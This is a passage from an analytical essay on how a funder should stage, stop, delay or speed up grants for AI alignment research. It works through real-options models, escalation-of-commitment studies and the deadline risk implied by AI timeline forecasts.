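An option to stop is worth nothing to a funder who never uses it. In the standing example with the stronger signal (70% hits and 20% false alarms), continuing after a bad result means paying $2m for an average benefit of $0.48m, a loss of $1.52m. Bad results occur 75% of the time, so continuing after all of them costs 0.75 × 1.52, or $1.14m, per seed grant. If x is the chance that the funder continues after a bad result, the plan is worth

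0.14 − 1.14x

in millions of dollars. This reaches zero when x is 0.14/1.14, or about 12%. One lapse for every eight bad results is enough to wipe out the plan's value.

| Chance of continuing after a bad result | Value with the stronger signal | Value with a perfect signal |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | $0.14m | $0.80m |
| 5% | $0.08m | $0.71m |
| 12% | $0.00m | $0.58m |
| 25% | −$0.15m | $0.35m |
| 50% | −$0.43m | −$0.10m |
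| 100% | −$1.00m | −$1.00m |

A funder in the last row pays for a test and ignores the result, so it does $0.2m worse than a funder that pays for the whole direction at the start.

A funder should continue a project despite a bad result if other evidence puts the chance that its direction is workable above the 17% break-even point. But only 3 in 75 bad results come from workable directions, so such a project would have to be about four times as promising as the average project with a bad result.

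### Why failure is hard to prove

Adner and Levinthal point out that when a team misses a technical target, it has shown only that it couldn't reach the target with the time and money it had. Another year might be enough. No number of failed attempts can prove that a project will never work, which they compare to Karl Popper's view that no number of successful tests can prove a scientific hypothesis. The method might also suit a different problem, and solving that problem can become the main reason to continue, even if it wasn't part of the original case for the project.

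People in the same organization also have different stakes in whether a project is stopped. Adner and Levinthal distinguish "holding the option" from "being the option". An executive with a dozen projects holds options and can lose one without much harm. The manager of one of those projects is the option, and may lose a career if it ends. That manager also knows less about what else the money could fund. Managers at one technology firm told Adner and Levinthal about a "death row" of projects that the firm had formally decided to end but kept reprieving.

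McGrath, Ferrier and Mendelow (2004) disagreed in *Real Options as Engines of Choice and Heterogeneity*, arguing that stopping is only one kind of flexibility, since a company can also shrink a project or change its purpose. They added that criteria fixed at the start reflect what people knew then, while the point of exploring is to learn something new. If a company can't stop a bad project, they said, the problem is how it manages projects, not options theory.

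Their main example is a team that Rita McGrath advised in 2001. The team planned a large, irreversible investment in Bluetooth services, assuming that millions of devices would be in use within three years. After her advice, it decided to start with small markets and test its assumptions cheaply. The company later moved the work into an existing business and closed the separate venture. This example could support either side, because the smaller plan made it cheaper to change course, but it is hard to say whether the company stopped the project or continued it under another name.

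In *Real options and real tradeoffs*, Adner and Levinthal (2004) replied that the trade-off between stopping projects easily and using unexpected discoveries is strategic, and that their critics had mistaken it for a problem of implementation.

For valuing a seed grant, Adner and Levinthal have the stronger case. The $0.14m figure assumes that the funder will stop after a bad result, and if it won't, the figure is wrong no matter who is to blame. A change of direction can be valuable, as McGrath and colleagues argue, but only if someone compares the new version with other uses of the money. In the standing example, another $0.2m test with the same signal is worth paying for if the new version has at least an 8% chance of being workable. A variation on an idea that has just failed may well have a lower chance than that.

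### Experiments on escalating commitment

Psychologists call it escalation of commitment when people put more into a course of action because it is going badly. Staw (1976), in *Knee-Deep in the Big Muddy*, tested this with 240 business students who played a company's financial executive. Some chose which of two product lines would get an extra $10m, and others read that somebody else had chosen. The students then learned how the product lines had performed and divided another $20m between the two lines. According to Bazerman (1984), escalation occurred only among students who had made the first choice themselves and seen it fail. Staw concluded that they were trying to justify their earlier decision.

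The result has not held up consistently. Białek, Węgrzyn and Meyers, writing in *Economics and Business Review* (2021), gave the same scenario to a larger sample and analyzed 365 responses. They found no escalation, and participants gave more money to the product line that was doing better. But they left out a step in which Staw had asked the students responsible for the first choice to explain it in writing, which might matter if escalation comes from the need to justify oneself. *A Replication and Extension of Three Studies Investigating Escalation of Commitment* (2025) reports partial support for Staw. FORRT's record of replications, *Knee-deep in the big muddy*, lists another from 2022 with mixed results.

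Experiments that involve real effort may be more informative than role play. In *Evaluating the Sunk Cost Effect*, Ronayne, Sgroi and Tuckwell (2020) had people work to earn a lottery, then offered to swap it for a plainly better one. About 23% kept the worse lottery. People's tendency to overvalue what they own accounted for only about a third of this. The 23% is nearly twice the 12% threshold, although keeping a lottery is very different from renewing a grant.

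Schmidt (1996), in *Escalation of Commitment in the New Product Development Process*, studied a setting closer to a go/no-go review. In the study, 285 business people from executive MBA programs reviewed a hypothetical product at three points in its development, and all of them saw the same discouraging forecasts. They were generally more willing to continue if they had started the project themselves or if the product was highly innovative. Their commitment weakened from one review to the next, but these two influences stayed just as strong. The credibility of the person supplying the forecasts made no difference.

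The effect of innovativeness should worry funders of speculative research, because they like unusual proposals most and so may be most lenient with the projects least likely to work.

### Investors and drug companies

In *Throwing good money after bad?*, Guler (2007) found that venture capitalists became less likely to end an investment as they took part in more rounds of financing, even though the expected returns were falling. They did this despite having experience, competition and their own money to discipline them. The study combined research on how investors make these decisions with data on US venture investments between 1989 and 2004. Guler attributes the pattern partly to politics within firms and partly to pressure from co-investors and the institutions that supply the money. She also warns that safeguards against one person's bias can introduce these group pressures.

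Rita McGrath, who had defended options reasoning against Adner and Levinthal, wrote on her website that the finding was "sobering" for people like her who recommend shutting down projects ruthlessly. She wondered whether ordinary companies would be much worse at this than professional investors.

Some investors stop failing projects at the right time. Guler's dissertation, *A study of decision making, capabilities and performance*, found that venture capital firms were about equally good at managing successful investments but differed significantly in their ability to end failing ones. Firms with more experience and less spare money were better at ending them, and this ability predicted long-run performance. Guler's *An Empirical Examination of Management of Real Options* suggests that signs of failure are more ambiguous than signs of success. Investors' industry experience and proximity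 to the company helped explain how they handled failures but not successes.

Ilan Guedj and David Scharfstein (2004) studied 235 cancer drugs that entered clinical trials between 1990 and 2002. Small firms that had never brought a drug to market were more likely than established firms to move a drug from Phase I to Phase II. Their Phase II results were much less promising, and fewer of their drugs went on to Phase III or won approval. The pattern was stronger among small firms with a lot of cash. Guedj and Scharfstein concluded that managers were reluctant to give up their only viable drug, whereas an established firm could move its money and staff to another drug.

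Eli Lilly set up a unit called Chorus in 2002 to avoid this problem. Chorus takes drug candidates from the laboratory to the first evidence of whether they work in patients. It has a small staff, hires outside contractors for most of the work, and is largely independent of the rest of Lilly. It aims to find out quickly and cheaply whether a candidate deserves full development, and other teams carry out the later trials. In a 2008 article in Harvard Business Review, Eric Bonabeau, Neil Bodick and Robert Armstrong described this division of work as separating "truth-seeking" from "success-seeking". Chorus staff who stop work on one candidate can start on the next, so a negative result doesn't threaten their jobs.

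In 2015, Paul Owens and colleagues at Lilly reported that Chorus had saved substantial time and money compared with the usual process. As insiders, they had a reason to present Chorus favorably, and Lilly didn't assign drugs to it at random. A cheap early process could also miss good drugs that a fuller trial would identify. Still, unlike urging people to be tougher, the design addresses the cause that Guedj and Scharfstein identified.

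### When it is right to continue

A funder can have good reason to continue a project after bad news. Li, James and colleagues (2007), in *Real Options: Taking Stock and Looking Ahead*, explain that a company can reasonably accept losses for a time if conditions might improve and restarting would be expensive. The more uncertain the prospects and the harder the decision is to reverse, the longer it should wait before leaving. They describe experiments in which people who received more variable feedback stayed longer in a losing market. On this view, some of what psychologists call escalation is reasonable caution about leaving too early.

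Money already spent can also make it right to finish a project that nobody would now start. Adner (2007), in *Real Options and Resource Reallocation Processes*, calls this "rational escalation". Suppose the funder in the standing example has spent $1.6m of the $2m follow-on grant when its estimate falls to 4%. Finishing costs $0.4m and is worth $0.48m on average, so the funder should finish. The danger is that $0.4m may not be enough. If the team keeps needing one more payment, the project can pass this test every time and still cost far more than it is worth.

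The value of a success also matters. If it were more than $22m, a funder that never stopped would still come out ahead on average, although it could save the cost of the seed grant. Above $50m, the funder would be right to continue after a bad result. A funder that believes a success is worth that much should say so when it makes the seed grant. If it raises its estimate only after a bad result, it is probably looking for an excuse to continue.

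Stopping too soon is the opposite error, and it is harder to detect because nobody sees what the abandoned direction would have produced. Economists often model exploration as a gambler choosing among slot machines that all stay available. Levinthal (2021) objects in *From Arms to Trees* that an opportunity passed over now may not be available later. When a research team disbands, much of its unwritten knowledge is lost. A funder who plans to keep a slow direction as a backup therefore needs to check that someone could still restart it.

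Managers may also overreact to their last mistake. In experiments with innovation managers, Nickel, Schuhmacher and Kuester found that persisting too long with a failing project affected later decisions differently from dropping a promising one too early. A funder that has just made either mistake should take care in judging the next project.

### A small field

Alignment research is a small field, and grantmakers and researchers often know each other. They may attend the same conferences, share friends and have worked together. A program officer who declines a follow-on grant may put someone they will see next month out of work. That researcher may have moved to another city or turned down a job at an AI company to do the work.

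Social rewards for persisting could make this worse. In experiments with 2,754 American adults, Umphres (2020) found that people who stuck with something after investing in it seemed more competent, warm and confident to others than people who gave up. Without an earlier investment, the pattern reversed. A program officer may therefore look loyal and decisive for continuing to fund a struggling team, and stopping may make the first grant look like a mistake.

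A venture investor describes similar pressure in the blog post *Sunk Costs*. He says investors who follow up only one seed investment in ten will get a reputation for it and may stop seeing the best opportunities. His own firm had followed every seed investment with another round, and most of these decisions were good, but a few were "marginal or outright bad". In the standing example, a funder should follow up only a quarter of its seed grants, so it would face the same problem with applicants.

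Many alignment organizations also resemble the small drug firms. A nonprofit built around one research direction has little to fall back on if that direction fails, so even honest staff will tend to find reasons to continue. A large grant paid in advance also lets them decide whether to stop, much as the small drug firms' cash did. A funder that supports several directions is better placed to make that decision if it withholds later payments until the review.

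Some people who doubt the value of AI safety research still favor funding it. They argue that a research program is easier to stop than to start, so continuing one keeps an option open. The usual objection is that people who are paid to do something will defend it, especially when outsiders can't judge the work.

Both claims are partly right, because funders can easily end payments but find it hard to decide to do so. Rebuilding a team can take years, and when MIRI closed its agent foundations team, the former members found no new institution to host them. A funder can usually let a single grant to two people run out. But once a research direction has institutes, training programs and its own reviewers, most of the people qualified to judge whether it should continue will depend on it.

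A funder can compare the cost of continuing a project with the cost of restarting it. Suppose keeping a small team together costs $0.1m a year and assembling a new one later costs $0.5m. Keeping the team as a precaution is worthwhile only if there is at least a 20% chance each year that the funder will need it again. A funder that can't say what event would make it need the team has little reason to keep paying for it as an option.

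### Making it easier to stop

The most direct remedy is to have someone other than the person who recommended the seed grant decide on the follow-on. The evidence for this is encouraging but not strong. *An Empirical Test of Staw and Ross Prescriptions*, by Dunegan, Barton and Duchon, found conditional support for the idea in a working organization. The 2022 replication in FORRT's record also tested a change of responsibility, with the mixed results already mentioned.

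A new decision-maker knows less about the project and will sometimes stop a good one. In the running example, wrongly stopping one in ten projects with good results costs $0.03m per seed grant. The funder recovers this if the change lowers its chance of continuing after a bad result by three percentage points. A funder that often continues after bad results would gain much more than it lost. The decision-maker should also be outside the team's circle of friends, which may mean hiring someone from another field.

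Another remedy is to let funding expire by default. Most research grants already end on a fixed date, which gives a foundation an advantage over a company whose projects continue until someone closes them. A foundation loses this advantage if renewal becomes routine, but can keep it by requiring a new case for each follow-on grant and judging it alongside new proposals. In the running example, a seed grant and any follow-on cost $0.7m on average, so the $2m that would go to a failed direction could pay for nearly three new attempts, worth about $0.4m in total after costs. Default expiry also prevents a "death row" of projects awaiting closure, because they end without anyone having to act.

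Slower work may need more time than this allows. The funder can agree to one extension in advance. But if its managers can change timelines, as ARPA-E's can, it needs to limit how often they do so.

People find it easier to leave a project when they have an alternative. McGrath and colleagues describe a study of the automated baggage system at Denver's airport, whose managers eventually backed away from a failing plan. The managers recognized the problem, re-examined their approach, looked for alternatives and then withdrew. Only one of these steps involved comparing the project's value with earlier expectations. The same article lists other measures that help, including public spending limits and making bad outcomes less threatening to the people responsible.

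A final grant can do this for researchers. The $50,000 promised to a team after a bad result, described in the previous section, could pay for a report on what went wrong and for putting the data and code in order. It would support two people for two months, assuming each costs $150,000 a year. It would not pay for further experiments, and the funder could not renew it. The researchers could apply again with a different idea.

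The payment can help the funder keep its promise to stop, as well as encouraging teams to take risks. It costs slightly under $0.04m per seed grant on average, so it covers its cost if it lowers the chance of continuing after a bad result by about three percentage points. If it cut that chance from 15% to 5%, the plan would gain $0.05m instead of losing $0.03m.

Nobody seems to have tested whether final grants make research funders more willing to stop, so those percentages are only illustrative. The report alone could be worth the payment. If one report in thirty stopped another funder from spending $2m on the same research direction, the saving would cover all thirty final grants.

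## The option to wait: when delay is worth its cost

A funder can also postpone the first payment. This may be right even for a grant that is worth more than it costs, because a grant made today replaces one the funder could make next year, when it might know more.

Pindyck (1990), in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, gives the example of a factory that costs $800 and makes one widget a year forever. A widget sells for $100 today. Next year the price will move to $150 or $50, with even odds, and stay there. At an interest rate of 10%, the factory is worth $1,100 on average, so building it now gains $300. A company that waits a year and builds only if the price rises gains $386 on average, in today's money.

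Waiting costs the company the first year's sale of $100. It saves about $73 in interest, because the company pays the $800 a year later. Half the time, it also avoids building a factory that would have lost $227, which is worth about $114 on average. The company should build at once if the factory cost less than $642, because the interest and the avoided loss would no longer make up for the missed sale, or if it could not build later.

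### The McDonald and Siegel rule

McDonald and Siegel (1982), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, studied a project whose value changes continuously by random percentages, much as a share price does. The right to invest never expires, so the owner can carry out the project at any time by paying a fixed cost, which can't be recovered.

The owner chooses a threshold and invests when the project's value first reaches it. A higher threshold means a larger gain, but the gain comes later and may never come. The best threshold balances these effects, and it is above the cost of investing whenever the project's future value is uncertain.

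The rule uses these quantities:

- V, what the project would be worth if the owner invested today
- K, the cost of investing
- r, the safe interest rate per year
- s, the standard deviation of the yearly percentage change in V
- d, the yearly cost of waiting, as a share of V

Pindyck explains d with an apartment building. Someone who holds the right to buy the building, rather than the building itself, doesn't collect the rent. For an owner who is indifferent to risk, V grows at an average rate of r − d a year.

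Call the threshold V\*. A dollar that arrives on the day V reaches V\* is worth (V/V\*)^b today, where b is the root above one of

0.5 × s² × b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − r = 0.

The first two terms are the average growth rate of V^b, so solving the equation gives the b at which V^b grows at the interest rate. A claim that pays nothing until V reaches the threshold has to grow at that rate to be fairly priced.

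The owner gains V\* − K on the day of investing, so the right to invest is worth (V\* − K) × (V/V\*)^b today. Raising V\* increases the first factor and shrinks the second. Setting the derivative to zero gives V\* = b(V\* − K), or

V\* = K × b/(b − 1).

If r and d are both 4% and s is 20%, the equation becomes 0.02 × b(b − 1) = 0.04. Then b is 2, and the owner should wait until the project is worth twice its cost. For a project that costs $2m and is worth $3m today, the possible thresholds compare like this:

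| Invest when the value reaches | Gain on that day | Worth today | Chance of ever getting there |
|---|---|---|---|
| $3m (now) | $1m | $1.00m | 100% |
| $3.5m | $1.5m | $1.10m | 86% |
| $4m | $2m | $1.13m | 75% |
| $5m | $3m | $1.08m | 60% |
| $6m | $4m | $1.00m | 50% |

Waiting for $4m is best, but it is only about an eighth better than investing now, and in a quarter of cases the owner never invests.

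The factor of two also depends on the inputs. With r still at 4%, the value has to reach these multiples of the cost:

| Yearly variation in value (s) | d = 4% | d = 8% | d = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.03 |
| 20% | 2.0 | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| 40% | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.5 |

The published version, McDonald and Siegel (1986), describes the inputs that lead to a factor of two as reasonable. They are reasonable for a business whose value is as likely to hold steady as in this example, but a high cost of waiting brings the rule close to the ordinary NPV test. If d were zero, waiting would cost nothing and the owner would never invest.

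### Acting before the information arrives

McDonald and Siegel open with a proposed canal through Everglades National Park. The government can postpone the canal, but it can't restore the park's ecology after building it. Environmental economists had already studied such decisions. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher concluded that efficient policy will generally place some restrictions on activities that cause irreversible damage. Henry, in *Investment decisions under uncertainty* (1974), considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. He showed that planners who replace uncertain values with their averages will choose irreversible acts too often, even if they don't mind risk.

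A two-period example with invented numbers shows why. A road through a forest would bring $5m in each period, after construction costs. The forest is worth $2m in the first period. In the second, it will be worth either $12m or nothing, with even odds, and the government will learn which before that period begins. Building the road would permanently destroy the forest.

Building now brings $10m. Preserving the forest in both periods brings 2 + 6, or $8m, on average. A planner who compares only these two plans will build. But the government can also preserve the forest for one period and then decide. It would keep the forest if it turned out to be valuable and build the road if not, for an average of

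2 + 0.5 × 12 + 0.5 × 5 = $10.5m.

Waiting beats building now by $0.5m and a permanent commitment to preservation by $2.5m. Environmental economists call the second difference the quasi-option value. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, argued that quasi-option value is formally the same as the value of postponing an investment. In this example the first is $2.5m and the second is $0.5m, because a planner who couldn't wait would build. Fisher's proof cancels the first-period benefits, which works only if that planner would have preserved the forest. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, treats the two values as separate concepts. A funder that reads about a positive "option value" should check which one the writer means, since a positive quasi-option value doesn't prove that waiting is best.

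If the government couldn't learn the forest's value before the second period, waiting would bring only $8m, so it should build now. OECD's *Quasi-option value* makes the same point about ignorance that delay can't resolve. It also warns that acting and waiting can both be irreversible. A government that delays action on climate change avoids spending money it can't recover, but the warming in the meantime may also be permanent. Similarly, a funder can't recover a seed grant, but if it waits, it may not be able to make up the lost year or bring back a team that has broken up.

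*Experimental Evidence on the Irreversibility Effect* (Rauchs and Willinger, 1996) found strong experimental support for Henry's prediction that people who expect to learn more will take a less irreversible position today. There is less evidence on how much value is at stake. The OECD chapter describes a 2002 study of Costa Rican forests, which found that uncertainty justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than estimating the forests' ordinary value correctly. The same may be true of research grants, where an error in the $12m estimate could easily matter more than a careful calculation of when to start.

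### What waiting can reveal

According to *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments*, delay can be better than acting now only if the later decision will be better informed or the action will have become more worthwhile. Whether a funder will be better informed depends on where the information comes from.

In his work on uncertain costs, Pindyck uses the term "technical uncertainty" for uncertainty that only doing the work can resolve. This kind of uncertainty favors starting early. Input costs, such as wages, change whether or not anyone does the work, so uncertainty about them favors delay.

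Pindyck calculated how technical uncertainty and uncertainty about input costs combine for a project that would be worth $10m when finished, with spending of at most $2m a year and an interest rate of 5%. With no uncertainty, the owner should start if the expected cost is below $8.9m. If all the uncertainty is technical and the standard deviation of the total cost is as large as the expected cost, the limit rises to $13.8m. If the only uncertainty is that input costs vary by 20% a year, the limit falls to $4.9m. With both, it is $7.6m, so the reason to wait outweighs the reason to start. If input costs vary by 10% a year instead, the limit with both is $10.2m, and the reason to start is stronger. Pindyck expects technical uncertainty to matter less than input costs for most large investments, but says the opposite may hold for research.

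In the standing example, there is technical uncertainty about whether the direction is workable. A funder that waits a year while nobody does the research will still put the chance that it is workable at 10%. With the stronger signal, the plan will still be worth at most $0.14m, and the funder will get that value a year later.

Uncertainty about whether developers will adopt the method is different, because the funder may be able to resolve it without paying for anything. Suppose adoption again has even odds, a workable direction is worth $24m with adoption and nothing without it, and the news comes within a year. A funder that pays for a one-year seed grant now will have the news before it decides on the follow-on grant, so the plan is worth $0.39m, as before. If the funder instead waits and pays for the seed grant only if the news is good, the plan is worth $0.49m, because half the time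 it saves the $0.2m the seed grant would have cost.

But the second plan finishes a year later. Both plans produce an average benefit of $0.84m before costs, so the delay cancels the $0.1m saving if it reduces that benefit by more than 12%. Starting the seed grant early is a cheap way to avoid losing the year, and the funder can still hold back the $2m until the news arrives.

### Reasons to delay alignment research, and reasons to start

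The best reason to delay is that future models may be better to study. AI companies will build them whatever a small funder does, so the funder can learn what they are like just by waiting. An experiment on today's models may also need repeating on models with a different design, as the recent decline in chain-of-thought monitoring shows. ARIA canceled its £18m phase largely because of what it had learned from models built elsewhere.

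Research tools may also become cheaper, especially if AI systems can do more of the coding and analysis. A predictable fall in cost is a reason to wait even without uncertainty. If better tools halved the cost of the seed grant within a year, waiting would save $0.1m and the 12% threshold would apply again.

A third reason to wait is that the problem may become clearer. Some of that clarity comes without research funding, for example when a deployed system fails in a way nobody expected. But much of it comes from research, so a funder that waits is partly relying on other funders to pay for that research, and it won't get done if they all wait.

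The reasons to start mostly concern things that time alone won't settle. A new theory doesn't become more coherent unless someone works on it. The repair to the debate protocol took five years, and a funder that waits to pay for theory until it wants to run experiments might have nothing to test. A theory grant is also usually cheap compared with large experiments, so the funder loses little money if the theory fails.

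Training takes a long time, and a funder can't make up for a late start by paying more. The funder also can't find out whether someone is good at this kind of research until they try it. Pindyck lists hiring and training among the costs that a company can't fully recover, which on its own would favor caution. But it is easier to redirect a trained researcher than a finished experiment, so training is a less risky commitment than its cost suggests.

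These reasons often apply to different parts of the same research direction. The funder can then pay for the theory and a small team now, and postpone the expensive experiments until better models arrive. According to Pindyck, oil companies did something similar in the mid-1980s, after oil prices had fallen and become harder to predict. They paid more than ever for offshore leases, which gave them the right to drill later, but spent less on developing them.

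### Where the rule fits research badly

After a good result from the stronger signal, the direction in the standing example has a 28% chance of being workable, so it is worth $3.36m on average. The follow-on grant costs $2m. Under the McDonald and Siegel rule, with r and d at 4% and s at 20%, the funder would wait until the direction is worth $4m.

This would be bad advice because the value of a research direction doesn't follow the steady random movement that McDonald and Siegel call crucial to their formulas. It starts at $1.2m, moves to $3.36m or $0.48m after the seed grant, and ends at $12m or nothing when the work is complete. If nobody works on the direction and no outside news arrives, the estimate stays at $3.36m, and a funder waiting for $4m could wait forever. There is also no price history from which to estimate s.

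Even if the assumption were right, the funder would gain little by obeying the rule. The formula values waiting at $1.41m, compared with $1.36m for paying at once. If waiting cost more than about 5% a year instead of 4%, the formula itself would recommend paying immediately. (This is before counting the chance that the results come too late to use, which the next section adds.)

The rule also assumes that the project will still be available whenever the owner is ready. An oil field stays where it is, but researchers without a grant take other jobs. Suppose the seed grant has given a good result and the news about adoption is still a year away. Paying for the follow-on grant now is worth $1.36m. Waiting for the news, and paying only if it is good, is worth

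0.5 × (0.28 × 24 − 2) = $2.36m

if the team is still there, ignoring any loss from finishing later. The funder should therefore wait unless there is more than a 42% chance that the team will break up for good.

It could also pay the team to stay together. Spending $0.1m on this for the year would be worthwhile if it lowered the chance of losing the team by more than about four percentage points.

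## Short AI timelines: how a deadline changes staging and waiting

Alignment research can finish too late to be used if developers have already released the systems it was meant for, or if AI systems have solved the problem another way. Deadline risk is the chance per year that either happens. It increases the loss from waiting, but it also makes slow projects less valuable, so it isn't always a reason to start now.

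### Deadline risk in the waiting rule

To include a deadline risk of q a year in McDonald and Siegel's rule for when to stop waiting, replace the last term of its equation, r, with r + q:

0.5 × s² × b(b − 1) + (r − d)b − (r + q) = 0.

The right to invest becomes worthless when the deadline arrives, so it has to grow at r + q until then to earn the interest rate r on average. With r and d at 4% and s at 20%, the equation becomes 0.02 × b(b − 1) = 0.04 + q. At q = 20%, b is 4, and the required ratio of value to cost, b/(b − 1), is 1.33, compared with 2 without a deadline.

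The same risk lowers V, the value of investing today. After a good result from the stronger signal, the direction in the standing example is worth $3.36m and costs $2m to complete. If the follow-on work takes two years, the direction is worth $3.36m only if the deadline doesn't arrive before the work is finished.

| Deadline risk per year | Ratio of value to cost required | Actual ratio after a good result |
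|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.00 | 1.68 |
| 10% | 1.46 | 1.36 |
| 20% | 1.33 | 1.08 |

The requirement falls, but the direction's value also falls and stays below it in all three cases, so a funder that followed the rule would wait. As before, waiting is a mistake if no new information is coming, and a 10% risk makes the mistake worse because each year of waiting loses 10% of the expected gain.

Even with a deadline, waiting can be worth more than funding now if it brings useful news. Suppose again that a success is worth $24m if developers adopt the method and nothing if they don't, with even odds, and that the funder will learn which in a year. At a 10% deadline risk, paying for the follow-on grant now is worth $0.72m, compared with $1.55m for waiting and paying only if the news is good, provided the team stays together.

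### Staging with a steady risk

Suppose the seed grant takes one year, the follow-on grant takes two, and the deadline risk is the same every year. With the stronger signal (70% hits and 20% false alarms), the plan produces an average benefit of $0.84m and an average follow-on cost of $0.5m. If the deadline arrives during the first year, the funder loses the benefit but also saves the follow-on payment. In millions of dollars, the plan is worth

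−0.2 + (1 − q) × (0.84 × (1 − q)² − 0.5).

The plan's net value is $0.14m with no deadline risk, $0.05m if the risk is 5% a year and −$0.04m if it is 10%. The plan breaks even at about 8% a year, or a one-in-five chance that the deadline arrives before the work is complete. Above 23% a year, the funder should decline the follow-on grant even after a good result.

If a success is worth $30m instead of $12m, the threshold for deadline risk rises from 8% to about 38% a year.

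A steady deadline risk of 10% only raises the limit above which full funding beats staging from $43m to about $45m. The change is small because full funding finishes the work a year sooner, but also commits the whole $2m before the funder knows whether the deadline will arrive in the first year.

### A known date

A fixed date has a very different effect. If everyone knows that the deadline will arrive in two and a half years, the staged plan can't finish in time and the seed grant is wasted. Full funding takes two years and is unaffected. It loses $0.8m in the standing example anyway, so the funder should pay for neither. If a success is worth $30m, the choice matters more:

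| Deadline | Seed grant first | Full funding at once |
|---|---|---|
| None | $1.40m | $1.00m |
| Steady risk, with an even chance of arriving within 2.5 years | $0.34m | −$0.28m |
| Certain to arrive in 2.5 years | −$0.20m | $1.00m |

The last two rows have the same median date but lead to opposite decisions. A steady risk leaves a 44% chance that three years will be enough, while a known date leaves none. A funder therefore needs to know how uncertain a forecast is as well as its median.

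Funders may also become less selective as a known date approaches. *Now Or Never* (Rötzer, 2015) models a company that earns 3,000 if it completes a research project within 20 periods and nothing if it is late. At each moment, the company can work at full speed, pay a small sum to keep the project alive and still learn about the remaining cost, or abandon it. When the deadline is far off, the company should work at full speed only if it expects the rest of the project to cost less than about 1,930. As the deadline approaches, this limit rises to about 2,360 because there is less time left to benefit from waiting. The limit then falls sharply because there is no longer enough time to finish.

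Rötzer also finds that the company should sometimes work at full speed on a project it can finish in time only with good luck. The calculation ignores past spending, so this is not the sunk-cost fallacy, though it can look like it. For a funder, the finding supports a late gamble only when the reward is large and the remaining cost could plausibly turn out much lower than expected.

### Saving time

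Funders who worry about deadlines often want faster seed grants. In the standing example, speeding up the follow-on grant helps much more:

| Change to the plan | Deadline risk at which it breaks even |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| Seed grant gives its result immediately | 9% |
| Follow-on grant takes one year instead of two | 13% |

The funder loses $0.2m if the deadline arrives during the seed grant, and $2.2m if it arrives during the follow-on grant.

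A shorter seed grant may also give a worse signal. At a deadline risk of 5%, halving the grant's length to six months adds only $0.006m to the value of the plan, and lowering the hit rate from 70% to 69% would cancel that gain. A quick experiment is a better choice if it is just as informative, but there is little reason to shorten a good one.

The funder could instead prepare for the follow-on grant while the seed grant is running, for example by recruiting staff or reserving computing time. At a 10% deadline risk, finishing six months sooner is worth about $0.03m in the standing example, or $0.11m if a success is worth $40m. Preparation costing $0.1m would cost more than it is worth in the first case and slightly less in the second.

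Running seed grants in parallel can save much more time. In the earlier case, one team is available, many directions are untested, and a success is worth $100m. The funder can pay for one seed grant a year until it gets a good result, or pay for ten at once and give the team the best direction. If all ten results are bad, the team starts on an untested direction.

| Deadline | One seed grant at a time | Ten at once |
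|---|---|---|
| None | $25.2m | $23.0m |
| Steady risk of 10% a year | $13.7m | $15.9m |
| Certain to arrive just after three years | $12.3m | $23.0m |

Without a deadline, testing projects one at a time is better because the funder usually needs only four seed grants. With a deadline, testing all ten at once is better because the extra grants cost little compared with the years they save. But this requires enough researchers to run ten small projects at the same time, and the funder can't learn from the first few before choosing the rest.

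### What forecasters expect

The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI progress, gives some of the earliest dates. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (10 November 2026), Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless somebody deliberately slows development. They define this roughly as the point when an AI company would rather use only AI researchers than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028.

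Forecasts made earlier in the year, using other definitions, gave much later dates. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence (AGI) exists. If AGI arrives by then, the median date was 2050. To count as AGI, an AI has to outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. On Metaculus, a forecasting website, the July medians were August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

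I convert these dates into rough annual risks of the deadline arriving. If the deadline has the same chance q of arriving each year, it has an even chance of arriving within M years when (1 − q)^M = 0.5. October 2032 is about six years away, so q is about 11%. For the expert survey, I multiply the 80% by one half, which gives a 40% chance by 2050, or about 2% a year.

| Forecast used as the deadline | Risk per year | Value of the standing example | Seed grant pays if a success is worth more than |
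|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute, AGI | 2% | $0.10m | $10m |
| Metaculus, first general AI system | 11% | −$0.05m | $13m |
| Metaculus, weakly general AI | 32% | −$0.20m | $25m |
| Lifland and colleagues, superhuman AI researcher | At least 45% | −$0.20m | $41m |

A funder unsure whether the first or the last row is right should make the seed grant only if it thinks the first is at least 77% likely to be right.

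A steady risk describes the last row poorly, because that forecast concentrates the danger in a single year. If the deadline is the end of 2027, a two-year project can't finish in time, however much a success is worth, and the funder should look for work that takes less than a year.

These milestones only approximate the date on which research becomes useless. Developers may settle on their methods earlier, or a superhuman AI researcher may make good use of a half-finished human idea. If a milestone has only a 50% chance of making the results useless, the deadline risk roughly halves. That would lower the second row's risk to about 5.5% and make the plan worth $0.04m.

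### Why the forecasts disagree

The AI Futures Project has changed its forecasts quickly. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported in April that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for an "automated coder" had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months. An automated coder is AI that a leading company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using. The August forecast, in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, was only slightly earlier. In August, Kokotajlo gave an even chance of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029.

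The main reason for November's change was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent researchers to Anthropic for 11 weeks. As The Indian Express reported in *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the researchers estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had been rising at 1.9 times the earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. They attributed most of the speedup to AI. The most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had given less than a 4% chance to an AI-driven speedup as large as the one the group inferred from the report.

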